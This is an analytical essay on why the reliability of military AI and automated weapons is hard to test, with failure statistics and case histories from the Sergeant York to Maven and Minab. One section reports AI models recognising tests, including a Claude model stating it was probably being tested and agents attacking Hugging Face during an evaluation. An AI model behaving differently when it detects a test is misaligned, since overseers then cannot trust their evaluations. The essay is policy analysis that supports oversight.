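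Software that controls aircraft has to meet a much higher standard. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, written at NASA in the early 1990s, Butler and Finelli consider a system allowed one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. It would run for an average of 10 billion hours, or more than a million years, before failing. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for one failure to 114 years, but fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

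Engineers usually hope to do better by finding faults and fixing them. Butler and Finelli studied a program that gave wrong answers for 98 per cent of inputs after its first repair and for less than 0.1 per cent after its sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs. But each remaining fault shows up less often than the one before, and testers would wait about 340,000 years for the 23rd fault to appear. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that the levels of reliability anyone can justify scientifically are "relatively modest".

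Few weapons have to meet the reliability standard for aircraft controls, and armies buy missiles that miss one time in ten. Extensive testing matters for failures that an army could not tolerate even once in a campaign, such as a fleet of drones attacking its own side.

### Rare targets and false alarms

Even when a detector's error rate is well measured, most of its flags can be false if the things it is meant to find are rare. Suppose a drone photographs 1,000 objects, of which 10 are military targets. Its detector finds 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other objects.

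| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 10 targets | 9 | 1 |
| 990 other objects | About 50 | About 940 |

Of roughly 59 alerts, only 9, or about 15 per cent, are correct. An army that fired at every alert would hit five or six wrong objects for each real target, even though both of the detector's advertised figures are accurate.

On a test range where half of the 1,000 objects are targets, the same detector would flag 450 targets and 25 other objects, so 95 per cent of its alerts would be right. A general who watched that test could honestly believe he had bought a system whose alerts are right 19 times out of 20. For its alerts to be right as often in the district, the detector's false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 per cent to about 0.05 per cent.

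A person who checks each alert can remove many of the false ones, and so can a second detector. If the second detector has the same error rates as the first and makes its mistakes independently, the two will agree on about 8 targets and 2 or 3 other objects, which raises the share of correct alerts to 77 per cent. But if both detectors mistake the same school buses for missile launchers, the second one adds nothing. Butler and Finelli make this objection to safety systems that compare several separately written programs, because nobody can prove by experiment that the programs fail independently at the very low rates that matter.

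### Good averages and consistent results

Current AI models share mistakes. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four that differ only in details such as names or layout. In one group about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version. The models got that version wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, but gave only 11 wrong answers across the other three versions combined. An army that checked its model's answers against a rival company's model might therefore get the same error from both.

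The exam was meant mainly to compare how often models are right on average with how often they are right every time. Each model answered each question six times. The researchers used the results to estimate each model's chance of getting all four versions of a question right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

| Model | Correct on one try | Correct 16 times out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
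| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

The five best models scored between 96 and 98 per cent on one try, but averaged 85.8 per cent when they had to be right every time. Opus trails Astra by less than 7 points on the first measure and by more than 29 on the second, because one error in a group of 16 fails the whole group. A buyer who compared only the usual single-try scores would think the two models were nearly equal.

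About 73 per cent of the wrong answers came from misreading pictures. Models miscounted objects, confused directions, and had trouble with partly hidden objects. Counting and locating such objects is a large part of finding targets. Giving the models longer to reason helped surprisingly little on visual tasks. It raised Gemini 4 Carbon's consistency on these tasks only from 67 to 70 per cent, compared with a rise from 55 to 97.5 per cent on mathematical and rule-following tasks.

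The exam overstates how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong. People are not perfectly consistent either. Individual volunteers answered 90.8 per cent of the original questions correctly, and someone with that score whose mistakes were independent would get 16 in a row right only about 21 per cent of the time. The exam also did not test any weapons, many of which use smaller networks trained for one job. Its results are better evidence that average scores hide inconsistency than that any particular targeting system is bad.

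### When war differs from the test

The 3/p rule assumes that future use will resemble the trials. Jones (2025), in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, quotes the software reliability researcher Lorenzo Strigini, who defends RAND's calculation but says it assumes "invariance in a system and the way it is used". That assumption fails in war, when both the system and the way it is used change.

The first problem with testing is that conditions change. Suppose a drone passes 3,000 trials in clear weather. That is good evidence that it fails less than once in 1,000 attempts in those conditions. But if a tenth of its wartime missions take place in smoke, and it fails 5 per cent of the time in smoke, those failures alone affect 1 in every 200 missions. Another 30,000 trials in clear weather would not reveal the problem, so the army needs trials in smoke. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that performance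 can also drift after a system enters service, sometimes in ways its operators cannot detect.

Simulation lets testers cheaply add smoke and thousands of other conditions. But they can simulate only what they have thought of, and the simulated smoke has to affect the sensors as real smoke would. *Box IV* (2026), a statement by the Stop Killer Robots coalition to the Geneva talks, accepts that realistic simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave, but argues that nobody could reliably test more complex ones this way. That seems too sweeping, because a simulation can still expose faults in a complex weapon. The objection is stronger against using simulation to prove that no faults remain.

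An enemy will deliberately look for conditions in which the weapon fails. Schraagen (2024), in *Responsible Use of AI in Military Systems*, notes that small alterations to a picture can easily fool a neural network that classifies images. If one alteration in a million fools a detector, testers who try alterations at random need about 3 million attempts to be 95 per cent sure of finding one. An enemy who captures a drone and copies its network can search far more efficiently. He can calculate how each change to the picture shifts the network's score and keep the changes that shift it towards a wrong answer.

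An average failure rate therefore means little against a clever opponent. If engineers train the network on known tricks, the opponent can look for new ones.

### New software and old results

Developers usually respond to a newly discovered trick by updating the system, but as Pan and colleagues warned, the old test results then no longer apply. A tester can either start counting trials without a failure again or assume that the update helped and caused no other faults, which is what the trials were supposed to establish.

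Suppose a test range can run 50 realistic trials a day. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would take 60 days, so an army that updates its drones every two weeks would never finish testing a version before replacing it. Engineers can shorten the work by repeating only the tests that an update might affect. That works well if they know which parts of the program do what, but retraining a neural network can change its behaviour almost anywhere.

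Commercial models change quickly too. Of the 18 models in *Humanity's First Exam*, 16 came out after the researchers finished writing questions in July 2026. The researchers used Gemini 3.5 Flash to help choose the questions, but by the main test Google had withdrawn that model and was redirecting requests to its successor. An army that rents a model over the internet could find its model replaced in the same way unless its contract forbids it.

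### Systems that recognise a test

A system can also pass every trial and behave differently in real use if it can detect when it is being tested. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars whose software recognised an official emissions test. The cars ran cleanly during the test, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Repeating the same kind of test would not have exposed the difference.

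Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model might learn similar behavior in training. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes produced statements that it was probably being tested. If a model behaves well whenever it detects signs of a test, even 3 million clean trials show only how it behaves when it detects those signs.

Testers can make trials look more like real use, or monitor the model after deployment. Realistic trials are harder to build for a capable model, which can detect clues that its testers missed. Tests can still catch capable models misbehaving, as when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation. The doubt applies mainly to the general-purpose models that armies might use for planning or as agents, because a small network that only sorts pictures of vehicles can't tell that it is being tested.

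### What a proof can cover

Mathematical proof covers a whole range of cases at once, so it doesn't need millions of trials. For example, a tiny detector might look at the brightness of two pixels, a and b, and report a tank whenever 2a − b is above zero. In one picture, a is 0.6 and b is 0.7, so the score is 0.5. If haze can change each pixel by up to 0.1, the worst case is that a falls to 0.5 and b rises to 0.8, which still gives a score of 0.2. The detector will therefore report a tank in all of the infinitely many pictures within that range.

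Real networks repeat sums like this through many layers, and between layers they commonly replace negative numbers with zero. A proof has to cover two cases for each number that might be replaced, one where it is and one where it isn't. With 300 such numbers, there are up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, too many to check one by one. Verification programs instead calculate rough bounds that cover many combinations at once, and split the combinations into separate cases only where the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

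In 2017 Guy Katz and his colleagues at Stanford applied this kind of reasoning to an experimental system for preventing collisions between drones and other aircraft. The system had 45 networks of 300 neurons each. They proved that several of the networks would give suitable advice across whole ranges of positions and speeds, and found a case in which one network broke a rule it was supposed to follow. Later programs can handle much larger networks, but the results are weaker for photographs. By 2024, even the best networks were provably correct on fewer than half of the small photographs in a standard set if each pixel could change by about 3 per cent.

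Apart from the size of the network, proof is difficult when engineers cannot state exactly what the system should do. They can specify this for collision avoidance, because its inputs are distances, angles and speeds. But nobody can write an equation for every arrangement of pixels that shows a civilian, so a proof about a photograph usually establishes only that the network's answer will stay the same if the picture changes slightly. Such a proof can hold even when the answer is wrong, so it could guarantee that a network that mistakes a bus for a tank will still do so in light haze.

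The engineers also choose how much change to allow. An enemy who throws a painted sheet over a truck changes pixels by far more than the 3 per cent allowed, so the proof no longer applies. AI may well make proofs easier to produce. Kelly and colleagues mention recent AI-assisted progress, with computer-checked proofs, on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But mathematicians had already stated that problem exactly, and no one has done the same for recognising civilians.

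### Making the problem smaller

Engineers who think they can establish reliability usually begin by limiting what the system has to do. A weapon for use only against ships in an empty stretch of sea has fewer things to confuse and fewer conditions to test. Limiting the number of decisions also helps. According to Butler and Finelli, a flight controller that handles ten inputs a second would take more than a million years to test, but one that handled one input a day could be tested in about 16 months if each trial took a tenth of a second. They had little hope for this approach in the real-time systems they studied, where inputs come quickly. It might suit a missile that makes one choice per flight, if its testers can produce enough realistic choices.

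Runtime limits are another way to reduce what engineers must prove. A separate, simple program can monitor the drone's position and shut down its weapons if it leaves a marked zone. Engineers may be able to verify a few hundred lines of ordinary code even when they cannot verify the neural network. If the network steers the drone out of the zone on 1 mission in 1,000, and the simple program has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a fault, the chance of an attack outside the zone is at most about 1 in a million per mission, as long as the two problems are unrelated.

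The calculation doesn't cover mistakes inside the zone, where the drone may still hit a bus. The limit also depends on reliable position data. If both programs use satellite navigation, an enemy who jams or fakes the signal can mislead them together. Their failures are then no longer independent, so the two small probabilities can't simply be multiplied.

### Waymo's record

Accumulated use provides the best evidence that an AI system can become dependable in a difficult public setting. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It calculates that its cars were in 82 per cent fewer crashes causing injury than human drivers would have been over the same distance in the same areas (about 180 instead of more than 1,000), and 95 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (about 3 instead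 of 58). Differences this large are very unlikely to be due to chance.

The company has an interest in these results, but researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) found a similar result. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the companies' accounts of incidents and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. On that basis, Waymo's driverless cars crashed 68 per cent less often than human drivers in the same places and years.

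The study also helps explain why Cummings found that in half of California's 2023 self-driving crashes, another car had hit the self-driving one from behind. Teoh and colleagues found that other drivers ran into the back of Waymo's cars 40 per cent less often than they hit human-driven cars from behind, while Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91 per cent less often than human drivers did. If that was already true in 2023, crashes in which the self-driving car was hit from behind may have made up a large share mainly because other kinds had become so rare. Cummings' data covered other companies too, so some of their cars may still have braked for obstacles that weren't there.

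The size of the improvement depends on the city and on what the researchers count. ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives the institute's results for three cities.

| City | Fewer crashes causing injury, according to Waymo | Fewer crashes, according to the IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 71% | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 65% | 71% |
| San Francisco | 90% | 35% |

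Of the three cities, San Francisco is Waymo's best result in one column and its worst in the other. Waymo adjusts its comparison for the neighbourhoods where its cars drive and for unreported injuries, which may explain some of the difference. Both methods favour Waymo in every city.

The record also has limits. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers on surface streets, leaving out freeways, and none of its cities gets much snow. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drove on urban roads mapped in advance. The 271 million miles cover many versions of the software, so they are better evidence about how Waymo develops and approves software than about the version its cars now run.

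Deaths are still too rare for a firm conclusion. At the national rate that RAND used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, so even a record with none would fall just short of RAND's standard. Sober, attentive drivers go about 200 million miles between deaths, according to an estimate by the safety researcher Philip Koopman cited in Brookings' *The evolving safety and policy challenges of self-driving cars*. Showing that self-driving cars match those drivers would take even more driving, about 600 million miles without a death.

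Before deploying a new release, Waymo prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is reasonable, rather than relying on mileage to decide whether the release is ready. It then uses the crash record to see how the cars have done. Waymo obtained most of its evidence by putting the cars into service, so Kalra and Paddock were right that test driving could not establish in advance whether they were safe.

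### What war does not allow

An army would struggle to copy this method, first because its drones' mistakes are harder to count. American rules require Waymo to report every crash in which somebody alleges an injury, and police and insurers keep their own records. After a drone strike, the witnesses may be dead and the wreckage behind enemy lines. If the drone mistakes a farm truck for an army truck and destroys it, its software may record a success. The measured failure rate will then be too low, and more missions will make the army more confident in the wrong figure.

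Waymo also has a good comparison group, because states have recorded human crashes over billions of miles. Armies seldom know how often their own soldiers misidentify people under similar conditions, so they cannot easily show that a machine does better. Arkin's test for ending his moratorium is whether machines protect civilians better than soldiers do, which requires this comparison.

A company can improve its cars by studying small mistakes that hurt no one. In 41 per cent of Waymo's reported collisions with vehicles or fixed objects, the impact changed a vehicle's speed by less than one mile per hour. A missile that hits the wrong target rarely does so little damage, so an army that wants to learn from minor mistakes needs to find them in exercises.

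Most other drivers brake or swerve to avoid hitting a Waymo, whereas an enemy tries to make an army's weapons fail and gets better at it with practice. Waymo can also start in one sunny city and expand when the results are good. An army may have to fight at a time it didn't choose, in a place where it has never tested its weapons.

Some military systems are more like Waymo's cars, in that they are used often enough to build up a record. Software that schedules fuel deliveries runs every day in peacetime, and its mistakes are easy to count. Air defences in a long war may face thousands of similar rockets. Even an attack drone can build up a record over years of fighting, though the results may not hold against a different enemy or in a different climate.

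Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that policymakers who cannot judge AI weapons from peacetime tests may seek out conflicts in which to try them. If so, doubt about reliability would lead to early use, the opposite of what campaigners for restraint expect.

### Which doubts will shrink

Average errors are already falling, and consistency is starting to improve. Claude Fable's score for getting *Humanity's First Exam* questions right every time rose from 49.7 per cent in version 5.1 to 73.7 per cent in version 5.2. That is much faster than the slight improvement Rabanser and colleagues found in agents, whose tasks take many steps. False alarms should fall too. Critics' arguments that rest on any of these faults should therefore weaken, as Rosert and Sauer predicted.

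Doubt about rare failures is harder to remove, because the less often a system fails, the more trials it takes to measure its failure rate. After 3,000 trials without a failure, a tester cannot tell a weapon that fails once in 5,000 missions from one that fails once in 5 million. Progress in AI does not stop enemies from looking for ways to trick a system, and they can use AI to find them. Faster progress also means more frequent updates, which leave less time to test each version. General-purpose models will probably get better at recognising tests as their other abilities improve.

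Whether these lasting doubts restrain an army depends on how bad a failure it fears. The army in the threshold model only needs to know that the failure rate is below 25 per cent, which it can show with 95 per cent confidence after 11 clean trials. If a failure might destroy its own air force, and the loss would be about 1,000 times the gain from a working weapon, the threshold drops to 1 in 1,000. The army then needs about 3,000 clean trials of every new version, in conditions that resemble the war it expects. Campaigners who want to use the limits of testing therefore have to persuade commanders that a rare failure could do that much harm to their own side, which another list of ordinary errors would not do.

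## What militaries did after AI and automation failed

Armed forces dealt with failures in automated weapons long before today's AI. Sometimes they cancelled the weapon or limited its use, but more often they repaired it or carried on as before. The most important questions in each case are who produced the evidence, who changed their conduct and for how long. Most of the well-documented cases are American, partly because Congress requires the Pentagon to report test results in unclassified form.

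### A gun that met most of its specifications

In the late 1970s the US Army wanted a gun to protect its front-line troops from helicopters. The Sergeant York used radar to find aircraft and a computer to aim its twin guns. To get it quickly, the Army planned to start production before testing it in realistic conditions. *Sergeant York* (1986), an audit by what is now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the contract tied orders to calendar dates rather than test results, and that its fixed prices put pressure on officials not to wait.

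The Army left the worst results of one trial out of its summary for Congress. Connor (1984), a GAO official, told senators that the Army had planned to fire 15,000 rounds and drive 4,000 miles. Testers ran out of time after about 3,600 rounds, and the gun broke down so often that it covered fewer than 300 miles. In the summary, the Army reported only that testers had completed fewer events than planned.

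In 1983 Congress set up an independent test office in the Pentagon. The next year the defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, put off further production of the gun until he had seen more tests. In 1985 the gun met 141 of the 163 contract specifications that the Army tested, but it did badly in simulated combat. The Army still judged it significantly better than the weapon it was replacing. The independent office judged it ineffective, only marginally better than the alternatives and too often out of action. Weinberger accepted the office's view and cancelled the gun in August, when the Army had received 64 of the 614 it wanted.

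Weinberger had reasons besides the tests to cancel the gun. Congress had made further money conditional on his certifying its performance, and a congressional aide told Time that Weinberger had to cancel it to keep any credibility with legislators. The Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* adds that he needed savings and that the cancellation saved $3 billion.

The Army cancelled the Sergeant York gun permanently but did not give up on automated air defence. Weinberger said that cancelling an ineffective weapon "doesn't eliminate the need", and by the next year the Army had a successor programme, according to Time's *Son of the Sergeant York*. FAS's *M247 Sergeant York DIVAD* counts four such systems that the Army cancelled over three decades, at a total cost of more than $6.7 billion. The Army finally met the need with a system that fired Stinger missiles, according to Defense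 Media Network.

### Aircraft shot down by their own side

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18, killing three crew members. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, still judged the Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Its crews fired at all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and succeeded at least eight times. But coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for each missile, so there were many chances for a rare error. Two of the Patriots' 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent that the U.S. Army Research Laboratory called unacceptable.

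The board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. The board was "puzzled" that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The operating protocol was "largely automatic", and the Army had trained its crews to trust the software. The board recommended giving crews more control.

The best account of what followed is Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017). Hawley was an Army psychologist who worked on the Patriot for more than 35 years. He warned against relying on its automatic mode in 1992, but says his warning had no effect. He is not a neutral source on a disaster he predicted, but the board also thought that crews had too little control.

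After the Tornado was lost, commanders tried to limit the software by putting the launchers on standby, so that it could not fire until someone had checked again. Then radar interference made the system report a missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers to ready, meaning only to prepare them, but the software was still in automatic mode and fired at once. The interceptor homed in on an F-18 instead. The limit failed because it relied on an officer remembering, under pressure, that the software would fire as soon as the launchers were ready.

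The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, then barred them from firing, even in self-defence, without its approval for each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that, so the rule in effect took the Patriot out of the war. Similar restrictions were still in force when Hawley wrote, about 14 years later.

This restraint carried little risk at first, because Iraq had no ballistic missiles left for the batteries to stop. It was also easier because the Army, not the Air Force, owned the Patriot. The Army mostly chose to repair the system. It added checks before a launch and taught crews to question the software, but it did not lengthen their training much. Hawley reports that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in later tests. The Army had therefore only partly fixed the defect, and the Air Force's limits remained in place.

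### A program that was sure of itself

In 2021 the Air Force found a different fault while testing an experimental target-recognition program, and no one was hurt. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reports that the program did well with data from a sensor that viewed a single missile from an oblique angle. When testers switched to a sensor that looked almost straight down at several missiles, the program was right only about 25 per cent of the time.

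It also reported 90 per cent confidence in its answers, so an officer who relied on that figure would have seen little reason to check them.

Major General Daniel Simpson, who disclosed the results, blamed the training data and did not think the Air Force should stop pursuing AI for finding targets. This was a natural response to an experiment, since there was nothing in service to withdraw. But better training data is hard to get because pictures of Chinese and Russian missiles are scarce, unlike the pictures of pedestrians that developers of self-driving cars can easily collect. Researchers increasingly generate artificial pictures.

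The Air Force has accepted some limits on other software. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports that Luke Cropsey, who ran the office building the service's battle network, wanted to keep AI to narrow uses where operators would have a fair idea of the right answer. In a 2025 planning experiment, AI produced battle plans quickly but made mistakes that only an expert would notice. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared sensor and ignore the clouds, according to TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. The general who described the results told Breaking Defense (2025) that a human would have to stay in the loop "for the foreseeable future". He also expected later versions to make fewer errors, so even supporters of this limit may expect to need it less.

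### Project Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to find objects in surveillance images, and it grew into the main American system for AI-assisted targeting. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Military Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. The software has probably improved since, but officials had these figures when they decided how to use it.

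Militaries used AI more after it failed. US Central Command relied on image recognition to suggest targets in Iraq and Syria, and people reviewed the suggestions. It also tried algorithms that recommended weapons and plans of attack, but found they did not work well, according to TweakTown's *US military uses AI to carry out air strikes*. By then one Army corps had shown that 20 people using Maven could do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. CSET's *Beyond Targeting* reports that American commands around the world have since embraced such systems.

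Having a person check each suggestion is a sensible restraint on a program that is wrong 40 per cent of the time, but the check weakens as the number of suggestions grows. If 20 people really do the work of 2,000, each has about a hundredth of the time for each target.

### Drones and drone boats in 2025

In July 2025 the Navy was demonstrating its autonomous boats near California when one stalled. While officials worked on the software fault, another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Weeks earlier a drone boat under tow had suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the sea. He was not seriously hurt. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that software failures and human error had both contributed.

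The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit then indefinitely paused a contract worth almost $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied some of the control software. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The Navy's buying unit also came under review, though its admiral had already lost his job over a separate complaint. Meanwhile, the programme continued. The unit began taking proposals for larger autonomous ships, and Congress had just voted almost $5 billion for autonomous vessels.

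Anduril also had several failures that year. In January a Ghost X helicopter drone crashed in Germany. Anduril blamed a rotor and said it had fixed the fault, but an Army officer still wanted better power management in extreme cold, according to DroneXL's *Anduril Altius drones crash twice* (2025). In May more than a dozen boats running Anduril's Lattice software failed to follow instructions and automatically went idle, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*. Boats should go idle when they malfunction this way, so the safeguard worked even though the mission failed. Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests* reports that two Altius drones crashed in Air Force tests in November, one after falling 2.4 kilometres.

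Anduril's broader reply was that these were isolated examples among hundreds of tests, and that failure is an unavoidable part of development. That is a fair point about testing. A company that tests more will crash more, and outsiders cannot calculate a failure rate without knowing how many flights succeeded. A broken rotor is also not a failure of AI. But the reply does not explain what happened in combat.

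Ukraine's security service, the SBU, stopped using Altius drones in 2024 because Russian jamming cut their communications and they missed their targets, according to Razomua.media's *Ukraine Rejects Anduril Drones Over Technical Problems*. Anduril says its drones hit a significant number of Russian targets. The SBU had alternatives, because Ukrainian companies made 96 per cent of the million drones that Ukraine sent to the front that year.

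Other customers kept buying from Anduril. In March 2025 Britain announced a £30 million contract to send more Altius drones to Ukraine's navy, and Taiwan's army told Reuters it had received 131 Anduril drones that year. Evidence that persuaded one wartime user did not create a coalition, or even a consensus within Ukraine.

### A network that nobody could check

Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes an internal memo that Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official, wrote in September 2025 about the prototype of a new command network. Anduril was building the network with Palantir and other companies to connect soldiers, sensors and commanders. Chiulli wrote that the Army "cannot verify that the software itself is secure". He found that any authorised user could open any application or data, whatever their security clearance, and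 that the system kept no record of what they did. One outside application had 25 serious flaws in its code, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment.

Anduril called the memo "an outdated snapshot" and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Chiulli's superior, Leonel Garciga, described the memo as part of the normal process of finding and reducing risks. Palmer Luckey, Anduril's founder, accused whoever leaked it of bad faith. He told Washington Technology (*Army to test next-gen C2 prototype for the second time*, 2025) that the company had simply turned on features that the first prototype left out. The Army went ahead with plans for a second field test.

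The repairs took about a month, by Anduril's account. That speed is plausible for access controls and activity logs, which engineers have known how to build for decades. It is less plausible for the outside applications, since a person has to assess hundreds of possible flaws. Pomerleau reports in *Army says it's mitigated ‘critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype* that the Army had reduced several of the risks, a more modest claim than Anduril's.

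### Fewer testers and fewer public reports

The public learned about the command network's flaws through a leak. Such findings usually come from the independent test office that helped to end the Sergeant York, but that office has been shrinking. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered it to cut what Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025) calls redundant and non-essential functions that slowed the delivery of weapons. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 126 to 30, then later rose to 45. Many of the original 126 were already vacant. Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025) counted 82 civilians working there.

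The office also oversees fewer weapons programmes. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the office's list fell from 265 programmes in the 2024 financial year to 173 in 2025, after years at 237 or more. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) explains that some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or ended. But by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 programmes on a fast track that skips many of the usual steps. The office's staff warned that the armed services could use this track to avoid tests the law requires.

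The office has also lost expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that defeated Altius in Ukraine. GAO warned of "undocumented shortfalls" in weapons that reach the troops, but it did not identify an example.

Hegseth has defended this trade-off openly, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." His argument deserves weight, because soldiers who wait years for a weapon are also in danger. The Sergeant York is a mixed precedent. The Army planned to put the gun into service in six and a half years by hurrying the program, but by the time Weinberger cancelled it, the Army expected to need at least ten. That was still faster than the 12-year average for seven other Army weapons.

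DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says the test office will use more data from contractors' own tests and combine stages of testing that used to be separate. This could reveal faults earlier, when they are cheaper to fix, but it could also make the office more dependent on the companies it is meant to check.

In July 2026 the Pentagon also took 25 years of the office's annual reports off its public pages. Officials told Responsible Statecraft that adversaries could use AI to combine scattered details into profiles of American weaknesses (*Why would the Pentagon want to hide weapons testing results?*). Legislators including Senator Elizabeth Warren objected in a letter that the reports were never classified and that the law requires an unclassified version (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). POGO, a watchdog group, found that the reports' old web addresses still worked in mid-August and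 has posted links to them.

The Pentagon's reason has some merit, because publishing a weakness helps enemies as well as critics. It also becomes stronger as AI gets better at combining details. If officials keep applying it, evidence that weapons are unreliable will become harder to find just as armies adopt more AI.

### Civilian deaths in Iran and Gaza

On 28 February 2026 a strike destroyed a primary school in Minab, Iran, killing more than 170 people, most of them pupils. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites American officials who told the New York Times that an ongoing investigation had found the United States responsible. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. The military's target database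 was old, and an automated replacement was years behind schedule.

US forces used AI heavily in this war. Admiral Brad Cooper, who led them, said in March that AI tools could cut some work from hours or days to seconds. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies this scale and pace as what was new, since armies had used AI in targeting for years.

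The known facts about Minab do not prove critics' further claim that relying too much on AI caused the deaths of civilians. A missed note in an old database could have happened in 2003, and it does not show that an AI system chose the school. AI may have contributed indirectly if it produced targets faster than people could check the records behind them. To settle the question, investigators would need to publish how the school entered the target list and who reviewed it.

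Some targeting experts want more automation in response, such as software that compares each target with public maps. That might have caught this error, but it would be repair rather than restraint. Restraint would mean striking fewer targets a day or assigning more people to review them. The Ukrainian drone makers that spoke to Military Times already follow a stricter rule. They all leave the final decision to strike to an operator, and one said this was to protect civilians.

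In Gaza, too, the use of AI is clearer than its effects. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict* describes Lavender and Gospel as systems that Israel has deployed for precise targeting. The most serious allegations come from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham for an April 2024 article in +972 Magazine. They said Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants and was wrong about 10 per cent of the time, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before approving a strike. If that error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people would have been wrongly marked. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said its analysts had to examine each target independently.

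The officers also said that the army checked a sample of Lavender's choices early in the war, found that about 90 per cent were right, and then approved its wider use. If they are correct, commanders approved the system because they considered its measured error rate acceptable, and the errors mostly harmed Palestinians.

### When armies held back

Those who stopped using a weapon or strictly limited it could easily do without it. Weinberger had older weapons that were almost as good as the Sergeant York, the Air Force had no more Iraqi missiles to stop, and the SBU could use Ukrainian drones instead. In the threshold model, all three stood to gain little from the weapon even if it worked. But a good substitute also makes it easier to drop a product without giving up the technology, which is a drawback for campaigners.

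Independent testers mattered in 1985 because they gave Weinberger an alternative to the Army's favourable assessment. An order from another service changed how the Patriot was used. Years of poor results in exercises and Hawley's warning had not, perhaps because the Army could ignore them. In both cases someone who did not run the programme imposed the decision, whereas the Army assessed its own command network and chose to repair it. The Defense Innovation Unit is a partial exception, because it paused a contract for technology it had bought itself.

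The longest-lasting limit in the record followed the deaths of friendly aircrew, while the much larger number of deaths at Minab has so far led experts to propose better software. This fits the idea that armies respond most strongly to harm to their own side, but two cases involving different weapons, 23 years apart, are not enough to establish it.

Whether a military shows restraint seems to depend less on being at peace than one might expect. The SBU and the Air Force both held back during wars, while the Navy kept buying drone boats in peacetime because it feared a Chinese attack on Taiwan. These patterns all rest on a handful of cases that became public.

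| Case | Defect | Response | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sergeant York, 1985 | Ineffective in simulated combat | Cancellation, then a search for a replacement | Permanent for this gun |
| Patriot, 2003 (Air Force) | Shot down two friendly aircraft | Restraint: no shot without specific approval | Until at least 2017 |
| Patriot, 2003 (Army) | The same | Repair: more checks and revised training | Still incomplete in 2017 |
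| Air Force target recognition, 2021 | About 25% accurate, 90% confident | Repair proposed: better training data | No halt to the research |
| Project Maven | About 60% accurate, under 30% in bad weather | People check its suggestions, but more commands use it | In wide use in 2026 |
| Altius in Ukraine, 2024 | Lost contact under jamming | The SBU stopped using it, while other customers bought more | Since 2024 for the SBU |
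| Navy drone boats, 2025 | Collision and sudden acceleration | Pause in one software contract, while buying continued | Indefinite |
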